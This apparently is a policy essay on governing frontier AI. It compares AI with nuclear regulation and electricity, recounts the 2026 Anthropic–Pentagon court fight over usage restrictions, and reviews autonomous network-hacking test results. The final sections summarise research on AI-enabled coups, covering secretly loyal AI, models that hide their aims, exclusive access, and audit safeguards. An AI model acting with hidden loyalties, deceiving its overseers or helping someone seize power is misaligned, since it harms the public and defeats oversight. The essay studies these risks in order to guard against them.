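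| Physical bottleneck | Fissionable material, which the state owned | Advanced chips, which companies own and rent out |
| Copying | A rival with the plans still has to build the plants | A rival with the weights needs only enough computers |

The origin of the technology mainly affects the cost of a government takeover. In 1946 the government already owned the plants, the material and the bombs, so Congress mostly moved property from one agency to another. A government that wanted to own frontier AI would have to take it from shareholders. Anthropic's future leases alone come to about ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's prices. But who invented a technology has little bearing on whether the state may regulate it. Governments set safety rules for airlines even though private inventors built the first aeroplanes.

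Civilian use is a bigger difference between the two technologies. Under the 1946 Act, the commission could not license any civilian use of atomic energy until it had reported on that use to Congress and 90 days had passed. Almost nobody lost a living because of this, since the industry didn't exist yet. AI already has a large civilian industry, and Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon equals only about 0.3% of the company's annualised revenue. The June 2026 directive was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Anthropic's ordinary customers. A government that tried to restrict AI as tightly as Congress restricted atomic energy would do this sort of damage constantly.

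Nuclear regulators can also draw a physical line between peaceful and military work. Most power stations use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%, or plutonium. The line is imperfect because the same plant can enrich uranium to either level, so inspectors have to visit to see which it is producing. With AI there is much less to inspect. A model that can find a security flaw for a program's owner to fix can also find it for an attacker to exploit. A company can train the model to refuse the attacker, but this refusal is a learned behaviour that the company can remove.

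Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. Few factories can make the best ones, large data centres are hard to hide, and a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A government could count chips much as the commission tracked uranium. But physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs (the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms), while programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. In 1946 Congress could safely exempt laboratories too small to make a bomb. A similar exemption for small AI developers would need a new threshold every year or so, and developers just below the old one might already have built something dangerous. Chinese companies have stayed close to the leaders with far less hardware, so chip controls seem able to slow a rival but not stop one.

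The last difference, ease of copying, weakens the analogy most. American secrecy rules didn't prevent the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, with help from spies. They also cut off Britain and Canada, which had contributed to the Manhattan Project, and pushed Britain towards building its own bomb. But even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed years to build reactors and separate plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product, although running many copies still takes a lot of hardware, so a thief who can't afford it gains less.

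A developer elsewhere can also catch up by legitimate means. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, found in 2026 that open-weight models were closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than in 2025, when they had trailed it by 6 to 10 months. It warned that the narrower gap might not last after the most recent jumps in ability. Even so, nothing in the record of AI suggests that a monopoly on any particular level of ability would last nearly as long as the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years.

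Control of the material was the first defence for nuclear weapons, and secrecy was the second. For a trained model, much of the protection comes from keeping the weights secret. This strengthens Aschenbrenner's case for guarding the weights well, but does less for the case that the government should own them.

### Electricity as an alternative comparison

A month after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepted its main premises: that investment in AI would grow enormously, that this would be enough to produce AGI, and that AGI would be essential to military competition. But he rejected one of its conclusions, objecting that the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on electricity. Yet private inventors and companies developed it, private companies still produce most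 of it, and no government closed off the industry to protect its secrets. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet followed a similar course. The armed forces bought what they needed, and often they weren't the largest customer.

Tabarrok explains this by arguing that the secrets lie in the last few stages of production. A B-2 bomber needs jet engines and a lot of electricity, but a country with plenty of both can't build one without particular engineers and blueprints. A government can therefore guard only those last stages and leave the earlier ones open. Seizing the whole industry would be very expensive and add little protection. He considers nuclear weapons an exception, because the government oversees so much of both their supply and the demand for them. The 1946 Act supports this, since its licensing rules applied as soon as uranium was taken from the ground.

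AI resembles electricity if a model needs large additions before it can serve as a weapon. The armed forces can then buy the same models as everyone else and keep their own additions secret. If a model needs no additions, it is more like a finished bomb, and Tabarrok agrees that governments would fight hard to keep it from others.

In 2024 he expected the additions to be large, citing evidence from Aschenbrenner's own essay. GPT-4, then one of the best models, could solve only about 2% of the problems on a test of real software engineering by itself. Devin, an agent that a separate company had built from such models, solved between 14% and 23%. Models also lacked context, such as knowledge of a particular organisation and its work. The armed forces have long experience of protecting that kind of knowledge, and can do so without controlling the companies that train the models.

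The argument is persuasive about secrecy, but it doesn't address Thompson and Smith's worry about the power of the company itself. An electricity company can do serious harm by cutting off its customers, but it can't use its product to attack them from a distance. If a model could break into an army's networks with little added to it, its developer would already have a weapon, whether or not the Pentagon bought it.

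### A model that builds its own tools

The AI Security Institute tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulations, The Last Ones, which has a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to break. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier networks, the builders did not plant a weak path for the model to find.

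The results appeared on 1 December in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
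| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the Institute had not seen models do in its networks before.

That last observation is a problem for Tabarrok's argument. In 2024, a language model needed a separate company's software to be reasonably good at programming. In this test, the models themselves supplied part of what was missing. For breaking into networks, the late stage of production that he expected governments to guard has become small, and an outsider could reproduce much of it for the price of a plane ticket.

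The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't apply to the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing safeguards matter less here than they would for a question about ordinary users, because OpenAI can turn them off, and so could a government that had the weights. The lack of defenders matters more, since a military target would have them.

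Tests on real software show larger gaps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its hard challenges in finding and exploiting unknown flaws, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The Institute nevertheless judged that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. A model can reach this rating either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Zero Energy looks like better evidence for the second.

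Breaking into a network is also only part of a military operation. Somebody has to know which network matters, when to act and what to do once inside, and Tabarrok expected armed forces to keep this sort of context to themselves. His comparison holds up well for drones, submarines and missiles, which somebody still has to manufacture. So AI currently resembles electricity for most weapons, although for cyberattacks it's getting close to being the weapon itself.

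This still doesn't make a good case for treating AI as Congress treated the bomb. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the National Cyber Security Centre has seen this rise since September 2026. The agency attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to others. It says the attackers aren't exploiting new kinds of weakness. These tools are much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, but their use shows that a government that seized the leading American companies would still face attackers armed with AI. Network owners also need the best models to find weaknesses before attackers do, whereas civilians have no comparable defensive use for atomic bombs. Both facts favour government influence over who gets a powerful new model first, which doesn't require owning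 the developer.

### Which parts of the nuclear system could transfer

State ownership of the plants and the material is the part of nuclear governance least suited to AI. It worked in 1946 because of three conditions, none of which holds for AI: the government already owned nearly everything, no civilian industry depended on it, and nobody could make a bomb without a material that the state could lock up.

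The rule that all information about nuclear weapons is born secret would transfer to AI almost as badly. Much of the knowledge behind frontier models is in published papers, and the rest is in the heads of people who change employers. A similar rule for AI would make criminals of university researchers and shut out allies. It would also let officials hide their own policies along with the dangerous details, which is the problem the scientists saw in 1945. A rule limited to model weights and working methods of attack would avoid most of these harms. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily followed something like it in their December announcement about cryptography.

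That announcement also suggests a use for a little-known clause of the Act, since the companies apparently chose to tell the government. In 1946 Congress required anyone whose invention was useful for atomic weapons to report it, whether or not the government took over the inventor's company. The Act's sixty-day deadline would be far too long for a flaw that somebody else might find next week, so an AI version would need a deadline of days.

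The conditions on contractors could also apply to AI companies. Companies that worked in government buildings were subject to reports, frequent inspections and background checks, but these conditions don't require the government to own the building. After 1954, private owners of reactors accepted licences and inspections on their own property. This makes the later Act a better model for AI than the earlier one, provided that the regulator keeps its threshold up to date and isn't also responsible for promoting the industry. The clause against monopoly would suit AI as well. It would require officials who license frontier companies to consider whether each licence helps the largest ones shut out the rest.

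The civilian commission set up by the 1946 Act would be hard to copy for AI. The Act divided roles sensibly. Civilians made the decisions, while the armed forces had full information and could appeal to the president. Trump's June 2026 order nearly reverses this by letting the director of the NSA decide which models the order covers. Congress could restore the older arrangement by statute. But the 1946 Act named only three grounds on which a president could remove a commissioner: inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 makes such protection very doubtful for a new AI commission, so a modern version would have to rely more on Congress itself. A president could not dismiss the members of a joint committee with a legal right to secret information about AI programmes, though they might come to share the outlook of the agency they were supposed to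 watch.

The separation of custody from use, which best restrains the armed forces today, would be the hardest part of nuclear governance to reproduce for AI. An Air Force unit can store a nuclear weapon for decades without authority to use it, and using it even once would be impossible to hide. But whoever holds a model's weights can run the model quietly, as often as the hardware allows. Congress could borrow the Act's rule on making bombs and require the president to renew consent for each offensive AI programme every year. That would make clear who approved each programme, but it would not control individual attacks. An intelligence agency that had the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra and ran it without safeguards could attempt thousands of break-ins a day, too many for any president to approve one at a time.

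## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Congress decided by statute who would control the atomic bomb, whereas in 2026 Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of AI through two contract clauses. The dispute that followed is unusually well documented because it reached two courts, which came to opposite results.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. It then used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on looser terms than the public gets. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence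 but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Amodei didn't think Claude was reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Since agencies say they can buy location data without a warrant, a promise to obey the law wouldn't rule out the kind of spying that worried Anthropic.

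Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either exclusion, so both depended on Pentagon officials complying with them. The company couldn't see what officials typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model once it was running on the department's systems.

The department had a reason to dislike Anthropic's restrictions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which no commander would want to do during an attack.

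### From the January directive to the removal order

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei and Michael continued to exchange drafts politely by email while both sides argued in the press.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

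Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Agencies with no military role began to comply the same day, and a State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, its main suppliers of computing power, because both also sell to the military.

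Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, though Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates the order to 6 March. The ban also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon.

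### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to defence, while his threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk implied that Claude was a danger. Lin took the first threat as evidence that the department didn't really expect Anthropic to sabotage its models. The threats were still consistent as bargaining, because the Pentagon wanted Claude on its own terms and, failing that, didn't want anyone in its supply chain to rely on it.

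Hegseth never invoked the Act, so the courts didn't have to decide how far it reaches. Anthropic could easily have carried out an order to drop the two exclusions, which were only written terms, but removing refusals it had trained into Claude would have been much harder. Engineers can't update a finished model like ordinary software, so Anthropic would have had to train a replacement, and the researchers it needed for that could have resigned rather than help.

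Compulsion would also have amounted to soft nationalisation. The Pentagon may have dropped the idea because it had another supplier. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Without an alternative, the government would have had a much stronger reason to carry out the threat.

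### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may hear challenges to exclusions under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The rest of the case went to Lin, a district judge in San Francisco, and covered Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on dealings with military contractors, and the designation under the other law, Section 3252, an older defence procurement law.

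On 26 March Lin suspended all three measures until her final decision. Michael called the suspension "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

The contractor ban was the easiest issue to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. On the designation, Lin held that Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will secretly sabotage or subvert a system. A supplier that openly insists on its contract terms doesn't fit that description. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures the department had considered and why they wouldn't work, but his letters didn't discuss any. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

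Michael's four-page assessment came after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. It warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no way to do this, and the government's lawyers stopped defending the point and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

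That left only the department's loss of trust, which Michael had attributed partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She also found that it had denied the company due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

Officials can be furious with a supplier and also sincerely afraid of it, so angry posts alone don't prove a motive. But once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to show that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. The record made this difficult, because the department had noted no supply chain concern about Anthropic before March and was still trying to sign a contract the day after the formal designation. At a hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract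 solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer wouldn't say yes or no.

The government also argued that it had acted as a customer, which would have given it more freedom to react to a contractor's speech. Lin replied that a customer can stop buying but can't forbid other companies to deal with the seller. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Lin had made the latter point in March, when she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude".

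### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The Washington case, No. 26-1049, concerned only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 Act. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing the military's AI purchases during a war.

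On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on how Claude behaves as well as on the contract. The restrictions Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

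Lin's findings answer only part of this concern. Anthropic can't access a model on a military network, but the model keeps its training and may refuse a request that nobody thought to test. The California case offered little evidence of actual refusals, however. The incident that government lawyers kept citing involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation abroad.

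The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favours regulating AI. It also found that the department notified Anthropic promptly and then gave it a fair chance to object.

That last finding is hard to reconcile with an August decision by the D.C. Circuit, which Lin cited. The court held that the government should have let Hesai respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". The 2018 Act lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons, but Lin had found no urgency in the similar designation before her.

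The appeals court majority deferred to the executive on whether restricted or unrestricted AI is more dangerous, saying that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her dissent rested on a narrow reading of the 2018 Act. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports her view that the Act's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

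Congress defined the risk as one that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. The last phrase is broad enough to support the majority's reading, but Henderson's fits the rest of the list better, since saboteurs and data thieves hide what they do. Under the majority's reading, a defence secretary could also exclude almost any frontier company, and choose which, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Thierer's examples of government abuse involve this kind of official discretion.

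### How both rulings can stand

The courts ruled on different measures under different laws, so the government can obey both.

| | Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's contractor ban, and the designation under Section 3252 | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 Act |
| Whom the law is about | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
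| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| What follows | Civilian agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may use it in their other business | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |

The difference in wording can explain why the two courts disagreed about the statutes, but not about the motive. That disagreement may be partly because Lin had to judge the whole campaign, including the president's insults and a contractor ban that nobody could defend. The exclusion before the D.C. Circuit was closer to what a disappointed customer might have done anyway.

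That is good reason to believe the Pentagon would have stopped buying Claude whatever Anthropic said in public, but it is weaker evidence that the department needed this law to do so. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out that the department invoked a rarely used statute instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

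Neither court has authority over the other. Appeals of Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal of her March order until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit now agrees with Lin about the motive, the Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Clearinghouse listed the case as still open in mid-November.

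### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts to finish. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off them and expected to move the rest by the end of the month, Constantin reports. This was slightly behind schedule, since the 180 days in the removal order ran out at the start of September. The Pentagon had found a new supplier within hours but needed more than half a year to replace Anthropic. During those months, it still depended on a company it had called a threat to national security, and Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months.

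In June a presidential memo barred all suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. The rule is a better response to the Pentagon's main fear than the designation was, because it applies to every company and restricts the conduct itself. But it also removes a possible check on government abuse, since a company that learned of such abuse and had the technical means to stop it would first need the government's permission.

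### OpenAI and the other suppliers

Hegseth's January directive applies to any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, so OpenAI and every other new supplier must accept any lawful use. According to a leaked memo from Amodei to Anthropic's staff, OpenAI and the department also agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". Amodei was writing as a rival who had just lost the Pentagon's business, so the memo is poor evidence of how well the layer works. If the layer can block requests, it could also fail a commander at a critical moment, which is what the D.C. Circuit feared from Claude.

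The Pentagon has made the same term compulsory for every supplier, so a company that insists on stricter contractual limits loses the work to one that doesn't. Refusal would be more effective if several leading companies refused together, which some of their employees seem to want. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's side had 15 such briefs, including some from industry associations and retired senior officers, while the Pentagon had one. But OpenAI and Google didn't file briefs of their own, even though doing so would have been a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a contract.

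Anthropic announced its next model, Mythos, on 7 April, five weeks after the designation. Ten days later, senior White House officials and Amodei discussed possible collaboration. Around the same time, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model, even though its parent department had just declared Anthropic's products a risk. Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as further evidence that it didn't expect sabotage. That interest also suggests that a lead in AI gives a company influence even with a government that is trying to punish it.

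### What the state and the company could each do

The Pentagon kept its rule that suppliers must allow any lawful use, and made refusal expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. But the government didn't seize Claude's weights, force Anthropic to retrain the model or remove its leaders. Thompson had expected the government to either subdue or destroy Anthropic, but by December it had done neither, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public. The courts were partly responsible, since Lin suspended the broadest penalties within a month. Nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared if the contractor ban had stayed in force.

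Anthropic could refuse the military, explain why in public and survive. But it couldn't prevent the two uses it objected to, because the Pentagon can attempt them with another company's model. Its refusal did more to inform the public. The government filed its whole record openly, including the emails and Michael's assessment, so outsiders could read how the Pentagon negotiates over autonomous weapons and surveillance. That is a real gain on the first test of governance risk, whether anyone can find out about a misuse. But it gave nobody a new power to stop one, and only Congress could write the two exclusions into law for every supplier.

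A single case can't show how often companies give way. Suppliers that accept the Pentagon's terms have no reason to sue, so their agreements leave no court record. The Trump administration also announced its reasons on social media, which gave Anthropic some of its best evidence. A more discreet government could let a contract lapse without comment, and the company would have little to show a judge. Anthropic could also afford the fight because its Pentagon contract was a tiny share of its revenue, while a start-up that depended on defence work would probably have accepted the terms.

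The dispute also didn't involve the situation that Aschenbrenner and Smith fear, in which one company alone has a decisive weapon, so the events of 2026 don't show whether the company or the state would win in that case.

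## Who could use advanced AI to seize power

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a person or small group, made possible by advanced AI. It is the most extreme form of both corporate concentration and military control, because a chief executive, a president or a general could attempt one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed study of the subject and covers all three cases. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world could prepare for AI much more capable than people.

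The three researchers are describing AI that doesn't exist yet, which would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. It could also control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They estimate that if such AI ran as efficiently as the human brain, AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030.

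### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn somebody. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, adds that the most capable subordinates are often the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to start a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to pick loyal but mediocre subordinates, and have governed badly as a result. AI might let them watch their subordinates more closely, or do without them.

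Coups depend on cooperation too. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. A plotter with a few battalions can beat a much larger army if each unit in that army believes the others have already changed sides. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

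Democracies have been more vulnerable to executive coups, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one at a time. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before this happened there. But even an elected leader who does this needs many supporters and has to offer them a cause they can believe in.

AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers would end a coup plotter's dependence on them. The plotter wouldn't have to persuade anyone, and strikes would lose their force. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even close allies with machines.

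### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty: AI systems openly obey one leader, even against the law or the interests of the institution they work for.
- Secret loyalty: AI systems appear to serve an institution but actually serve somebody else, as a spy does.
- Exclusive access: a few people have AI that is much better than everyone else's at things that help in seizing power.

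Openly loyal AI could come about without anyone planning a coup. A president could argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, and a war scare could cut short the debate over how they should respond to illegal orders. The right behaviour is also hard to define. In a constitutional crisis, officials disagree about what the law requires, and robots that always obeyed the supreme court would let its judges seize power.

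Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims in simple ways. Forethought thinks it would currently be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. It would become easier if AI did most of the development work, or if the company developing the model had much better AI than its auditors had.

Exclusive access could arise inside an organisation as well as between rivals. A company might keep a dangerous model from the public and most of its own staff, while its chief executive or a senior official demanded unrestricted use. That person could then ask the model how to get systems loyal to them adopted elsewhere, so exclusive access could lead to a second risk factor.

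### What company leaders, presidents and officers have and lack

Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to plot to seize power. It ranks them only for secret loyalties, where it considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk.

| | Company leaders | Heads of state | Military officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command of force at the start | None | Lawful command of the armed forces, in many countries | Lawful command of their own units |
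| Openly loyal AI | Can demand it inside the company | Can demand it across government and the armed forces | Can press for it in their own service |
| Secretly loyal AI | Best placed, because they control training | Would need help from developers, but may not need secrecy | Would need help from developers |
| Exclusive access | Have it until they release a model | Must demand it from companies or take over their work | May get it through security clearances |
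| Who could stop them | The government, their own staff, auditors and rival companies | Courts, legislators, officials, soldiers and voters | The head of state and other officers |

A company leader's main difficulty is secrecy. Davidson told AXRP that a company might not know for years whether its secret was safe, because someone with a stored copy of the model might later test it with better methods. He expected that superintelligent AI could eventually find a way around this. Many specialised systems, rather than a general-purpose model, would directly control drones, so the company would also need its hidden influence to survive in all of them while military contractors checked the designs.

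A president can attempt a coup openly, without a brilliant strategy or secret technology. In the simplest version, the United States rushes military robots into service during a confrontation with China, and the president insists that they follow presidential orders. Davidson thinks such an army would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. Opponents with equally good AI would struggle to respond because they couldn't install it on the government's robots, and anyone who tried might look like the one attempting a coup.

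Officers have trained forces and experience commanding them, but in a democracy they need many colleagues to cooperate. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers use privileged access to AI to convince the rest of the army that their coup has already succeeded. This is the method Singh describes in earlier coups, with better tools, and it works only because most of the army relies on the same AI adviser. It would be much harder if different units used different AI suppliers.

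Heads of state therefore seem the greater danger in the near term, since they already have the force and can claim the loyalty openly. Numerical estimates give this view only limited support because they are little more than guesses. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". He didn't divide it between companies and presidents, and he saw arguments on both sides about which kind of coup was more likely. The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only a company leader account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points, mainly because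 a company has to get past its own government.

### Where a company's coup could be stopped

In Forethought's corporate scenario, AI takes over a company's research and progress accelerates. The company replaces its employees, invents years' worth of new technology in months and raises trillions of dollars, which it spends on factories and general-purpose robots. When the government finally tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build weapons, uses them against the country's leaders and seizes power.

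The government in this scenario acts too late, because by then the company can turn its factories into an arms industry. The best time to intervene is before the factories are built. Forethought recommends that governments closely oversee any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons, whatever its official purpose, and bar companies from using powerful AI for weapons research without supervision. While the company still has human employees, they could raise the alarm even earlier.

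That much construction would be hard to hide, and the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline in a single evening in June 2026. The scenario is therefore most believable if officials notice but choose not to intervene, perhaps because they need the company's technology or taxes.

### Where a president's coup could be stopped

In the corresponding scenario for a head of state, a new agency takes over all frontier AI development in the name of national security. The leader gains exclusive personal access to its best systems. With their help, the ruling party wins landslide elections, while the government watches the population and selectively prosecutes its opponents. The leader then secretly causes a national emergency, blames a foreign country and claims emergency powers. By the time the leader dissolves the legislature, nobody can resist effectively.

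The best chance to stop this is at the start, when the legislature could refuse to create the agency or insist that opposition members, courts and independent auditors can see how officials use its AI. Later checks are weaker. Judges can throw out selective prosecutions, but only one case at a time, and voters can't easily tell that a persuasive campaign had unfair help. The army in this scenario is human, so soldiers could still refuse to enforce the emergency.

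The company's coup ends in open violence, and a government watching for a private army might notice it. The president's coup mostly looks like ordinary politics until near the end, and nobody can call in a stronger authority against a president.

### Safeguards, and the trouble with them

Forethought wants companies and governments to agree on rules before AI becomes capable enough to help with a coup. It says AI should follow the law, refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI systems and, when it works for the government, not serve any political party. It also says that no single person should command enough military AI to take over a country, and that the armed forces should buy their AI from several independent suppliers. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that one company's model could control a robot while a rival's model could shut the robot down.

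To enforce the rules, independent auditors would examine models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and companies would adopt security measures that constrain even their top executives. Companies would also tell employees, expert bodies and legislators from every major party what their most capable models can do. If publishing an ability would be dangerous, they would share it with several trusted organisations so that no group had it alone.

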